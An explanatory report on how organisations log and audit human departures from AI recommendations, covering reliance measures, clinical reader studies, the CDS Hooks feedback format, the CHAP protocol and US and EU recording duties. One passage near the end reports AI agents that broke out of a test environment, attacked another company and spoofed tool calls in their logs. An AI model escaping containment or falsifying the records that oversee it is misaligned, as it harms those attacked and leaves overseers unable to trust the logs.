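# Logging and Auditing Human Departures from AI Recommendations

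## What a departure from a recommendation is

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. For example, a hospital system suggests a dose and a doctor prescribes, a risk assessment places a defendant in a category and a judge sets bail, or a screening tool scores job applicants and a manager hires one of them. Some of these tools learned patterns from past cases, and others apply rules that people wrote by hand, such as a dosing guideline. The person can usually decline the recommendation, and many organisations record when that happens so that someone can later check, where possible, who was right.

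Decisions made with AI recommendations follow much the same order everywhere. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes it with four variables. The tool turns the data on a case, X, into a recommendation, R, which may be yes, no, or no recommendation. A person sees R, adds whatever they know privately (a hiring manager may have talked to the applicant, which the software cannot do), and makes a decision, D. An outcome, Y, follows. In practice there is also a step between D and Y, when someone carries out the decision or fails to. A decision record is the set of linked entries for one case, covering the recommendation, the final choice, the reason for it, the action, and the outcome. Organisations differ in which of these entries they keep, and in the file formats and legal duties behind them.

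Records of departures have four uses. They help explain individual cases, such as when a patient complains and the hospital has to reconstruct what the software proposed and what the doctor did instead. They help an organisation check the system, since a suggestion that most doctors refuse is probably bad or at least badly timed. They also help it check its staff, since a doctor who refuses what all her colleagues accept may need training, or may know something they don't. Finally, developers can use the corrections to train the next version of the tool. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for logging the joint work of people and AI agents, gives a similar list but warns that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, so nobody should treat their corrections as automatic ground truth.

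Ignoring that warning does the most damage when a program is trained on the log. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) imagines three clinicians who get the same advice, to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission. An experienced internist checks kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug on his own declines and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A program that counts votes would find two in favour and one against, though only the internist weighed the advice on its merits. The log also records doubt about one's own skill the same way as doubt about the drug. If 35 of 50 clinicians declined for the nurse practitioner's reason, the program would learn to stop recommending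 the drug even though the advice was right. Singh and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and say that validation of their wider framework is still under way, but this problem doesn't depend on the framework.

### Counting departures

A departure is a final choice that differs from a recommendation the person saw before choosing. The recommendation must have been definite enough that a choice could match it or fail to, and the person must have been free to follow it. A doctor whose pharmacy has run out of a drug has not really departed from the advice to prescribe it. A choice can be a departure whether it rescues a patient or harms one. Judging whether a departure was appropriate requires a reference standard, which is whatever an audit treats as the right answer, such as a later outcome or the judgement of an expert panel.

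Suppose a city office oversees 1,000 buildings. Its software recommends inspecting 300 of them and skipping 700. The staff go through the list, skip 60 of the 300, and inspect 40 of the 700.

| | Staff inspect | Staff skip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends inspecting | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Tool recommends skipping | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The office departed from the AI's recommendations 100 times, by skipping 60 buildings it was advised to visit and visiting 40 it was advised to leave alone. An interface that prompts for a reason only when someone dismisses a warning will record only the 60 skipped buildings, because advice to leave a building alone produces no warning to dismiss. The office visited 280 buildings in all and could find violations only in those.

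### Agreement, adherence and reliance

The staff and the tool gave the same answer on the other 900 buildings. Saying that the staff followed the tool would confuse agreement with adherence and reliance. Agreement means only that the two answers match. Adherence means doing what the tool advised. If a manager approves an inspection but no inspector turns up, the office has agreed with the tool without adhering to its advice. Reliance means changing one's mind because of the advice. An inspector who visits the burnt-out warehouse as recommended, but would have gone anyway, agrees with the tool and adheres to its advice without relying on it.

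An entry for the action is enough to separate agreement from adherence. Reliance needs something that most working logs would have to add on purpose, a pre-advice judgement: the person's own answer, which they record before the recommendation appears. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their formal definition. They write the level of reliance as

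γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

where y^H is the person's own first answer, y^AI is the tool's, and a is the final choice. In words, it is how often the person ends up with the tool's answer in the cases where the two started apart. Where they started together the quantity has no value, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same restriction. Of the 240 buildings that staff inspected on the tool's advice, they might have picked 200 unprompted, or 20. The office's table would look the same.

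For a recommendation to inspect, there are four possible sequences.

| First judgement | Recommendation | Final choice | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Agreement; whether the advice mattered is unknown |
| Skip | Inspect | Inspect | Agreement after a switch, which is evidence of reliance |
| Skip | Inspect | Skip | Departure; the person kept their own view |
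| Inspect | Inspect | Skip | Departure from an answer the person had shared |

Cover the left-hand column and only two sequences remain, one agreement and one departure.

In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants answered once before the advice and again after it. The review distinguishes the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the tool's) from the switch fraction (how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice). About half of the 22 experiments score any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as "over-reliance", even if the person was already wrong before the advice appeared, and this convention still causes confusion. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer scheme in 2023 that gives no label to cases where the person and the tool were both wrong from the start. The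 newer scheme seems plainly better here, because someone who was wrong before the advice and stayed wrong may not have relied on the tool at all.

McLaughlin and Spiess treat compliance as a question of causal inference. In their account, whether a person complies depends on what that person would have done under other recommendations, but a log records only what they did under the one the tool gave. They assume that advice can pull people towards the recommended action but never push them away from it. Under that assumption, departures are more informative than agreements. Someone who skips a building despite advice to inspect it would also have skipped it without advice, so the departure shows their unprompted choice. Someone who inspects as advised may have complied or may have meant to inspect anyway. The assumption fails for people who do the opposite of what the software proposes because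 the software proposed it, though there are probably few of them.

A comparison group can partly substitute for a record of each person's judgement before seeing the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw an AI's recommended treatment on screen chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians deciding without the AI chose the same plan in 8.0%. The display therefore accounts for about 19 percentage points of the matches, and the rest would have happened without it. The comparison can't show which physicians changed their minds, or on which patients.

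*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people may consult an AI as their primary source, in which case there is no initial decision to record. A student who opens ChatGPT before thinking about the question may rely on it completely, but the formula above can't measure that reliance without an initial decision to compare.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, the change of mind has a size as well. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

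weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a shop's planner expects to sell 100 coats, the forecasting tool recommends ordering 140, and she orders 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way from her figure to the tool's. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. If a colleague first thought of 128 coats and also ordered 130, his weight would be 2/12, or about 0.17. Both planners ordered ten coats fewer than the tool recommended, so a log without their first figures would show the same departure for both. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses the index because a final answer close to the model's can come from someone who moved a long way or from someone who started nearby.

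When the first answer equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined, which leaves the same gap as in the yes-or-no case. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the value can also fall below zero or rise above one, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A planner who starts at 139 coats, sees a recommendation of 140 and orders 136 scores −3, which suggests strong rejection even though the order changed by only three coats. The financial-literacy study set values below zero to zero and values above one to one. This keeps one extreme value from dominating an average, but it also counts people who moved away from the advice as having ignored it.

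### The ear-disease reader study

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows what a first judgement adds to a medical record. Thirteen clinicians (three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents) diagnosed 100 ear images on their own. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with a deep-learning model's predictions available. For the main question, they chose between chronic otitis media, fluid in the middle ear, and neither. Two otologists had labelled each image independently, and their shared label was the reference standard. The team had excluded every image on which the two disagreed, so the hardest cases are probably missing. The model matched the reference standard on 95 of the 100 images.

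Thirteen clinicians each assessed 100 images, for a total of 1,300 assessments. In 499 of these, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's. The clinicians then accepted the model's answer in 395 cases (79.2%) and rejected it in 104, either keeping their first diagnosis (90 cases) or moving to a third one (14 cases). The final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the model's answer and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

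A log of final diagnoses alone would have omitted most of this. The published counts imply that the clinicians' final answers matched the model's in at most 1,163 of the 1,300 assessments, about 89%. In 395 of those matches, the clinician had changed their answer. In the remaining 768 or so, the clinician had given the model's diagnosis three months before seeing it. A hospital that saw only the 89% figure might wrongly conclude that its doctors nearly always defer to the software.

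The 31.7% is a poor summary of the data on its own, and it doesn't show that clinicians should never depart from the model. The model was wrong on five images, which gives 65 assessments in which a departure could have been right. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis by rejecting the model in 33 of them, about half. They also rejected it in many cases where it was right, and junior residents did so most. Only 8 of the junior residents' 48 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 11 of 26 for professors. The ranking of senior residents and professors means little with groups that small.

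The 395 acceptances may not all reflect reliance on the model. Every clinician read alone first and with the model three months later, so the difference between sessions also includes the effects of learning, memory and ordinary inconsistency. Yi and colleagues report another 33 assessments in which the clinician's first diagnosis was right and matched the model's, but the clinician switched to a wrong one in the second session. The model's advice is unlikely to have caused these changes, because it supported the original diagnosis, and the team attributes them to variation within the same reader. If clinicians sometimes abandon a diagnosis they share with the model for no reason, some of those who moved towards the model would have done so without it. Yi and colleagues suggest varying the order of the sessions between clinicians in future studies, which would help to separate the effect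 of the advice from changes over time.

### Where the definition strains

A doctor who halves a recommended dose has neither followed the advice nor refused it. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, each treatment plan was a square on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) along the other. The grid let them distinguish plans next to the recommended one from those further off. Physicians shown a recommendation chose a neighbouring plan in 33.2% of decisions. Their departure rate was 73.2% if only exact matches count as following the recommendation, and 40% if neighbouring plans count too.

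Those near misses should have their own category. Physicians without AI chose neighbouring squares just as often overall (33.3%), but the pattern changed with the quality of the advice. With AI, neighbouring choices were less common where the advice was good (21.3%, against 48.7% without AI) and apparently more common where it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%, though that gap could be chance). Where the advice was poor, the five sepsis experts who had rated the options were also far more likely to consider a neighbouring plan optimal than a distant one. Physicians seem to have been correcting weak advice, and a yes-or-no field would record those corrections as refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives air traffic controllers more options: accept, override, modify, seek verification from someone else, disable the function temporarily, or escalate. For doses,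 the log should record both the recommended and chosen amounts, and the auditor should set the tolerance before counting departures.

Postponement is harder to classify because there is no choice yet to compare with the recommendation. *A pharmacist-led medication review service with a deprescribing focus* reports that physicians rejected 56% of 221 recommendations from a human pharmacist, accepted 30% and deferred 14%. Excluding the deferred recommendations raises the acceptance rate to about 35%. A deferral becomes a departure only once it is too late to follow the advice, as when the tool recommends an inspection this week and nobody has gone by the following Monday. An auditor can apply that rule only if the recommendation came with a deadline. McLaughlin and Spiess point out more generally that a yes-or-no entry leaves out timing and effort.

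Some recommendations get no answer. *Anticancer Dose Adjustment for Patients with Renal and Hepatic Dysfunction* covers advice based on a written guideline, not machine learning. Physicians answered 320 of 392 dose recommendations and accepted 98.4% of those, turning down five. The other 72 got no reply, and counting them as refusals would raise the number of departures from five to 77. The patient's chart can show whether the dose changed, but not whether the physician disagreed, forgot, or never saw the message. Unanswered advice therefore needs its own entry in the log. The protocol by Shahid and colleagues requires that a deliberate "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from a timeout.

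Some tools display information without recommending an action. If a tool gives a building a risk score of 0.62, the inspector has nothing definite to depart from unless the office has already decided what to do at that score. If the office's rule is to inspect everything above 0.6, skipping the building departs from both the score and the rule. An auditor who sets the threshold afterwards will record departures that didn't happen. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) treats AI displays as collections of separate cues, such as a predicted risk or the frequency of a plan among similar patients, each of which can shape a decision without anyone accepting or rejecting it. For displays like that, "departure" is probably the wrong thing to log.

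One of the prototypes in that study recalculates its risk figures for whichever treatment plan the clinician selects, and Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues note that this interactivity makes the AI's influence on a decision harder to determine. Someone could also use recalculation to hide a departure. For example, a caseworker who wants a low-priority rating but gets a high one could change the entries about the family until the tool recommends a low one. Her final choice would then match the recommendation on file, and a simple comparison would find no departure. Auditors can detect this if the log keeps every recommendation with its inputs and they compare the final choice with the first recommendation. This comparison will also flag a caseworker who corrected a real typing error, so auditors have reason to look at the edits before accusing anyone.

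People edit almost every AI draft before sending it, so a word-by-word comparison would find departures everywhere. An edit should count as a departure if it changes the decision in the text. Shahid and colleagues record this with a flag, "intent_preserved", which is true when the person refined how a decision was expressed and false when they substituted another decision. They think the two need different fixes, since frequent rewording points to a problem with how the agent communicates and frequent substitution to a problem with its judgement. But the flag can be set wrongly. In their own sample record, a reviewer warms up the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds a sentence saying she has requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The sample marks the intent as preserved, but the edit is a departure because the draft did not request a credit. Comparing the commitments in the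 two texts (amounts, dates, a yes or a no) takes longer than setting a flag, but it would have caught this departure.

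## What a decision record must contain

An auditor usually arrives months or years after a decision and must rely on the records kept at the time. The city office in the inspection example could count its departures because it had kept both the software's list and the staff's choices, but it could not measure reliance because it had not kept the staff's first judgements. Each field that an organisation leaves out of its decision records similarly prevents it from answering some question later.

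| Field | What it holds | What an auditor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and input snapshot | An identifier for the case, and the data as they stood when the tool ran | Was the advice poor, or was the tool working from wrong data? |
| System version | The model or rule set that ran, with its thresholds and settings | Did departures rise because the staff changed or because the tool did? |
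| Recommendation as displayed | The exact wording, score and confidence on the screen | What did the person turn down? |
| Whether and when the person saw it | The time of display, and any sign that the person opened it | Did anyone reject this advice, or did nobody read it? |
| Pre-advice judgement | The person's own answer before the advice appeared | Did the advice change anyone's mind? |
| Final choice | The decision itself, with amounts where there are any | How far did the choice depart from the advice? |
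| Reason | A code, a comment or both | Did the person doubt the advice or have some other ground, such as a patient's refusal? |
| Decider | Who chose, and in what role | Do a few people account for most departures, and did they have the authority? |
| Timestamps | A time for each step | Did the choice come after the advice, and how long did the person spend on it? |
| Action carried out | What somebody then did, and when | Did the outcome follow from the choice or from something else? |
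| Outcome and its date | The later result, and when somebody observed it | Who turned out to be right, and over what period? |

An auditor can often recover some of a decision record's entries from other systems. Pharmacy records will show the dose dispensed, and the court file will contain the bail order. But nobody can later recover what was on the screen, whether the doctor looked at it, or what she would have prescribed before seeing the AI's recommendation. An organisation that can add only a few new fields should probably start with those.

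A decision record must contain a snapshot of the inputs the tool used, because people may correct the data later. Suppose a laboratory reports a patient's potassium as normal, a tool recommends a drug based on that result, and the doctor prescribes it. Two hours later, the laboratory corrects the result to dangerously high. If an auditor reruns the tool on the corrected chart, it will advise against the drug, and the doctor will appear to have departed from a recommendation she actually followed.

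An employer or hospital that rents its AI as an online service needs to record the model it requested and the model that actually ran as separate entries, since a supplier can replace the model without changing the product name. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes the same distinction in its proposed log format for AI agents that write software.

The record should include both the confidence score the tool computed and the form in which the inspector saw it. For example, a tool may compute a risk of 0.62 but show the inspector only a red bar marked "high". The record should also include the model version, because a score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from its successor. Shahid and colleagues treat confidence in their protocol as simply a number that the model reports, and leave the operator to check how reliable it is.

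### The CDS Hooks feedback message

Hospitals already have a standard format for part of this record. *CDS Hooks*, from the health data standards body HL7, describes how a hospital's record system can request advice from outside software at set moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order. The request typically identifies the user and the patient and may include clinical data. The outside software returns "cards", which contain information or suggestions that the doctor can accept or reject. The record system can then send back a feedback message reporting what happened to the card.

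HL7's *Logical Model* sets out every field of that message as it stands in the working build of version 3.0.0, which HL7 has not yet formally published. An invented message, with the identifier shortened, might look like this:

```
{
  "feedback": [{
    "card": "9c1f...",
    "outcome": "overridden",
    "overrideReason": {
      "reason": { "code": "tolerated-before" },
      "userComment": "Took this in March without trouble."
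    },
    "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-12T09:41:07Z"
  }]
}
```

The outcome must be either "accepted" or "overridden". If the doctor accepted the card, the message must list the identifiers of the suggestions she took. If she overrode the card, the message may include a reason as a code, a comment or both, but it is valid without one. The timestamp marks when she acted on the card.

The word "outcome" can mislead auditors here because it refers to what the doctor did with the card. The format has no field for what happened to the patient or whether anyone gave the drug.

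The feedback message also has no field for the user or the patient. If somebody kept the original request, the service can find both by matching the card's identifier to it, and may recover the input data the same way. An auditor with only the feedback messages could count overrides but not tell who made them or which patients they concerned.

Ignored cards cause a worse problem. The standard lets the hospital's system decide whether to display a card, and the feedback message has no value for "shown and ignored". Suppose a service sends 1,000 cards and receives feedback on 300, of which doctors accepted 60 and overrode 240. The same feedback is consistent with three departure rates. The rate is 80% (240 of 300) if the hospital never displayed the other 700 cards, 24% (240 of 1,000) if doctors saw all 700 and followed them, and 94% (940 of 1,000) if doctors saw all 700 and did something else.

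Partial acceptance is also easy to miscount. A card might suggest stopping one drug, starting another and ordering a blood test. If a doctor accepts only the blood test, the "accepted" message contains only that suggestion's identifier, and a simple count will treat her as agreeing with the whole card. An auditor who has the original card can work out which suggestions she did not accept.

A message that records only whether a doctor accepted or overrode a suggestion does not show how she changed it. For example, one doctor might accept a suggested dose of 10 mg and then edit the order to 5 mg, while another dismisses the suggestion and types 5 mg herself. Their patients get the same prescription, but the first doctor's message may well read "accepted" and the second's "overridden".

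When a card only gives a warning, a doctor who heeds it has no valid way to record an acceptance. An "accepted" message must name at least one accepted suggestion, and the card contains none. The override rate among feedback messages about such cards will therefore be 100%, however useful the warnings are.

HL7 allows extra named properties in the message, so a hospital and its supplier could add a field for ignored cards or edited doses. An auditor from another hospital would need to know what that private field meant.

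### Edits in the CHAP proposal

CHAP, a draft protocol from Shahid and colleagues, bases the override record on the person's edits. When a reviewer changes an AI agent's draft, the record should keep a snapshot of the original, a list of the changes, the final version, the reviewer's name, a rationale, the policies that applied, and the time. For the halved dose, it would show 10 replaced by 5, so nobody would have to classify the edit as either "accepted" or "overridden".

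Auditors can also use the stored edits to check the optional "intent_preserved" flag. If a log contained the flag but no edits, they would have to trust whoever set it.

The log records each correction as a new entry and keeps the old one. This matters for departures because people change their minds. If a caseworker rejects a recommendation in the morning and accepts it after a call from her supervisor, a system that overwrites her first choice would show only that she agreed.

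CHAP has no standard entry for a judgement the reviewer made before seeing the draft. Its "shadow" mode is a partial substitute, recording the agent's output without showing it to anyone while staff decide the same cases themselves. The log then shows how often staff and agent agree when the agent cannot influence the staff. The physicians who worked without AI in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues provided a similar baseline. The shadow-mode baseline becomes less reliable once the agent goes live, because the staff, the cases and the agent may all change.

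The protocol from Shahid and colleagues also omits later outcomes. They list eight questions that an organisation using it should be able to answer, including which version of the agent produced a draft, what the reviewer changed and why, and whether anyone has altered the log, but none is about whether the decision turned out well. An organisation could attach an outcome to the case later, but would have to design that link itself.

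### The US certification rule

US law requires some feedback records, but fewer than one might expect. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for the software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patient records. Developers join voluntarily, but most healthcare providers have certified software because they need it to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

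The relevant criterion is section 170.315(b)(11), and the text in force since 2024 appears in ONC's guide to it, *Decision support interventions*. Certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" interventions and let a limited set of people export that feedback in a computable format. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location.

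Evidence-based interventions include alerts that someone wrote from a clinical guideline. The rule classes tools that derive their output from patterns in training data separately, as "predictive" interventions, and the feedback requirement does not apply to them. Certified software must therefore support feedback on a hand-written dosing alert but need not support it for a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis. A hospital may still log departures from the sepsis model, but certification does not guarantee that its software can do so.

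The duty falls on developers, who must supply the capability. Doctors do not have to give feedback, and hospitals do not have to export it. The six required items also leave out the patient. An export with only those items could show that a particular doctor overrode an alert in a particular clinic on 3 March, but nobody could use it alone to find out what happened to the patient.

The US rule is more flexible than HL7's message about how to record what the doctor did. ONC's explainer, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), lists viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding and modifying as examples of what a developer could record under "action taken", so two certified products may offer their users different choices.

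ONC has since narrowed the criterion in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions remains but moves from paragraph (b)(11)(ii)(C) to (b)(11)(ii)(B). The rule does not extend the requirement to predictive tools.

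ONC removed the "source attributes" and the risk-management requirements. Under the 2024 text, a developer that supplied a predictive tool had to describe, among other things, the tool's intended patients, training data and known limitations, and how often it would be updated. An auditor could use such a description to judge a departure. If the developer had cautioned against using a tool on children, a paediatrician who ignored its advice would need little further defence. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects many of the removed capabilities to depend on contracts now, so hospitals will have to ask for them.

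The table compares the two formats and the US minimum with the fields listed earlier.

| Field | HL7 feedback message | CHAP override record | US minimum (evidence-based only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | By matching to the request | Task identifier | Not listed |
| Inputs | By matching to the request | Through citations, if the agent made them | Not listed |
| System version | No field | Through the linked task | Not listed separately |
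| Recommendation | Card identifier | Snapshot of the draft | The intervention |
| Seen or not | No field | No field | Possible under "action taken" |
| Pre-advice judgement | No field | No field | Not listed |
| Final choice | Accepted or overridden | Edits and final version | Action taken |
| Reason | Optional | Rationale and tags | If the user gave one |
| Decider | By matching to the request | Reviewer | User |
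| Time | Date and time of the response | Date and time of the edit | Date |
| Action carried out | No field | Only if someone logs it separately | Not listed |
| Later outcome | No field | No field | Not listed |

### European and British duties

The EU AI Act applies well beyond hospitals. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many tools for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Four of its articles are relevant to recording human departures from AI recommendations.

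Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires a design that lets those people disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

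None of these articles explicitly requires the log to show when somebody overrode the system, what they chose instead, or why. Article 12 arguably implies this, since a run of overrides is a fairly obvious warning that a system may be going wrong, but a provider could argue that inputs, outputs and error messages are enough. The first reading seems stronger, but an auditor who relies on it may find that the provider took the second.

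The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, Article 12 lists the log's minimum contents, which include the identity of the people who verified a match but not whether any of them disagreed with the system.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

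The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to log when a person overrides an AI system and why. This is guidance on how to comply with the law, not a separate statutory duty, and the regulator's newer text from 2026 is a draft that may change. Organisations still have a practical reason to follow it, because UK law attaches extra safeguards to significant decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that claims its staff make the real decisions will want evidence that they sometimes disagree with the machine.

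### Choices that never reach the log

A decision record exists only for cases that produce an entry, and which cases do so depends largely on how the software is set up. In CDS Hooks, the hospital's system can add its own conditions for requesting advice, based on the user or the stage of work. US certified software must let administrators choose which interventions each role receives. A nurse and a doctor treating the same patient may therefore see different alerts. If the hospital switches off an unpopular alert for doctors in June, overrides will fall in July even if neither the advice nor the doctors' decisions have improved.

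Shahid and colleagues give an example policy for how closely a person should review an agent's work once the agent is in full use. High-risk tasks always get a full review. Other tasks get a full review if the agent's confidence is below 0.70, a spot check if it is from 0.70 up to 0.85, and no review or only occasional sampling if it is higher. This saves a lot of time, but people rarely get a chance to disagree with the agent when it is confident, so an agent that is confidently wrong would leave hardly any departures in the log.

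Under CHAP, the software should record each of these routing decisions with the policy and scores behind it, so an auditor can at least count the cases nobody reviewed. To learn how many of those a person would have changed, the organisation has to send a random sample of the high-confidence cases to reviewers. Hospitals could likewise record each card they suppress and whom they hid it from, and have someone review a sample.

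Fixed menus also limit what the record can show. CHAP lets an agent ask a person a quick question during a task, such as whether to refund a customer or replace the item, with a deadline and a default that applies if nobody answers. A clerk who thinks the customer should get neither can't select that answer. She might pick the closer option or let the deadline pass, which triggers the default. Unless the log marks defaults separately, an auditor will think she chose the default herself.

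### Whether a complete log proves oversight

Some organisations will want to present their logs as proof that people are really in charge, and there is a reasonable argument for this. Rules like Article 14 require that a person be able to overrule the system. If a log contains hundreds of overrides by named staff, each with a reason and a time, then the staff had that power and used it. If any change to the log would be detected, the organisation cannot have secretly tidied it up before the inspection. Without such a log, an organisation can offer only policies and assurances.

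Shahid and colleagues supply much of what this argument needs, including signed approvals that an auditor can replay years later. They leave it to organisations and their regulators to decide what evidence is sufficient, and they acknowledge that their protocol cannot prevent a person from approving a draft without reading it.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, also describe the limits of signatures. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record is true or includes every relevant fact, and it can't prevent someone from deleting the record. In their own format, each record of an agent's work must name an accountable owner, but the entry for human reviewers is optional, so a record could pass every technical check without naming a reviewer.

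A log is also harder to trust when the AI system can write to it. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log used to check on a system should be kept where the system can't reach it. Kainan and Hershman recommend this, but they describe a design and report no results from using it.

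Even in an honest and complete log, timestamps can give good evidence that oversight failed but only weak evidence that it worked. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office approves a recommendation to stop someone's payments. If the log shows that she approved it four seconds after a twelve-page file appeared, an auditor can be fairly sure that she didn't read the file on screen. If it shows that she took ten minutes, the auditor can't conclude that she read it, because the file may have sat open while she took a phone call.

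Overrides are also limited as evidence of good oversight. They show that the reviewer could reject a recommendation, but not that she rejected the right ones. Judging that requires a reference standard, which the log may not contain.

An organisation can also comply with a recording duty and still delete its records before it can use them to assess its decisions. For example, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool after December 2027 might keep its logs for six months, assuming no other law requires longer. Its managers reject some candidates the tool ranked highly and hire others it ranked low. When the new hires have their first appraisals after twelve months, the employer has already deleted the recommendations it would need to compare them with.

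Keeping everything for longer also creates a conflict, because these logs are full of personal data. Shahid and colleagues suggest storing sensitive material outside the permanent log and keeping only a reference and a hash in the log. A hash is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. The organisation can then delete the material when its retention period ends. But a hash can only confirm that a document somebody produces is the original. If the organisation has deleted a candidate's file and kept the hash, the auditor will know that a manager rejected a recommendation about that file but cannot find out what was in it.

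## Recorded reasons and what they are worth

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software warns that the two drugs interact, and she overrides the warning with the code "patient tolerated before". The log doesn't show why she entered that code. It may be the cause of her choice, if she remembered that the patient took both drugs last spring without trouble. It may be a justification, if she had already decided to prescribe and then picked a true fact that would look acceptable in the file. Or it may have been the option that closed the window fastest.

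An auditor needs evidence from outside the reason field to tell these apart. Careless clicking is the easiest to detect. If a hospital shuffles the menu of reasons and people still choose whichever one is at the top most often, they are choosing by position. Entries made within a second of the window opening also suggest careless clicking.

Separating a cause from a justification is harder, because the recorded reason may be true in either case. An auditor can confirm from the chart that the patient has taken the two drugs together before, but not that this influenced the doctor. The auditor also needs to compare overrides with cases where doctors heeded the warning. If 60% of the patients in overridden cases had tolerated the combination, and so had 60% of the patients whose doctors changed the order, past tolerance doesn't explain which doctors overrode. A better test would be an experiment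 in which the hospital displays the patient's history with the warning in a random half of cases. If tolerance drives the choice, doctors who see the history should override more often for patients who have tolerated both drugs and less often for patients who have never taken them together.

### Ten US sites

The largest comparison of reason codes comes from Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*. They collected data for 2016 from ten US healthcare organisations whose software warned about drug interactions. The warnings came from hand-built tables of drug pairs, not machine learning. Users saw about 3.1 million warnings, overrode 91% of them, and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides.

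The ten sites offered 177 different reasons between them. One site had a menu of 100 and two had menus of three. Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons into 12 categories.

| Category | Example from a menu | Overrides | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | 795,990 | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 411,782 | 9 |
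| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Patient tolerated before" | 117,923 | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" | 101,593 | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 84,911 | 7 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 52,886 | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | "Entering an historical medication" | 51,570 | 2 |
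| Agreement, though overridden | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 3 |
| See comments | "Other (free text)" | 8,387 | 3 |
| Order is urgent | "Emergency" | 5,220 | 4 |
| Error in data | "Data error" | 2,841 | 2 |

The top three categories account for 78% of the reasons, but this is weaker evidence about American doctors than it seems. A single site, which required a reason for every override, supplied about two thirds of the entries, so the totals mostly reflect its menu of 16 options. Half of the sites did not offer "will monitor", so their doctors had to choose something else or leave the field blank. Where reasons were optional, users gave them for between 8% and 82% of overrides, depending on the site. The sites at both extremes had menus of three options, so a short menu does not guarantee that people will use it.

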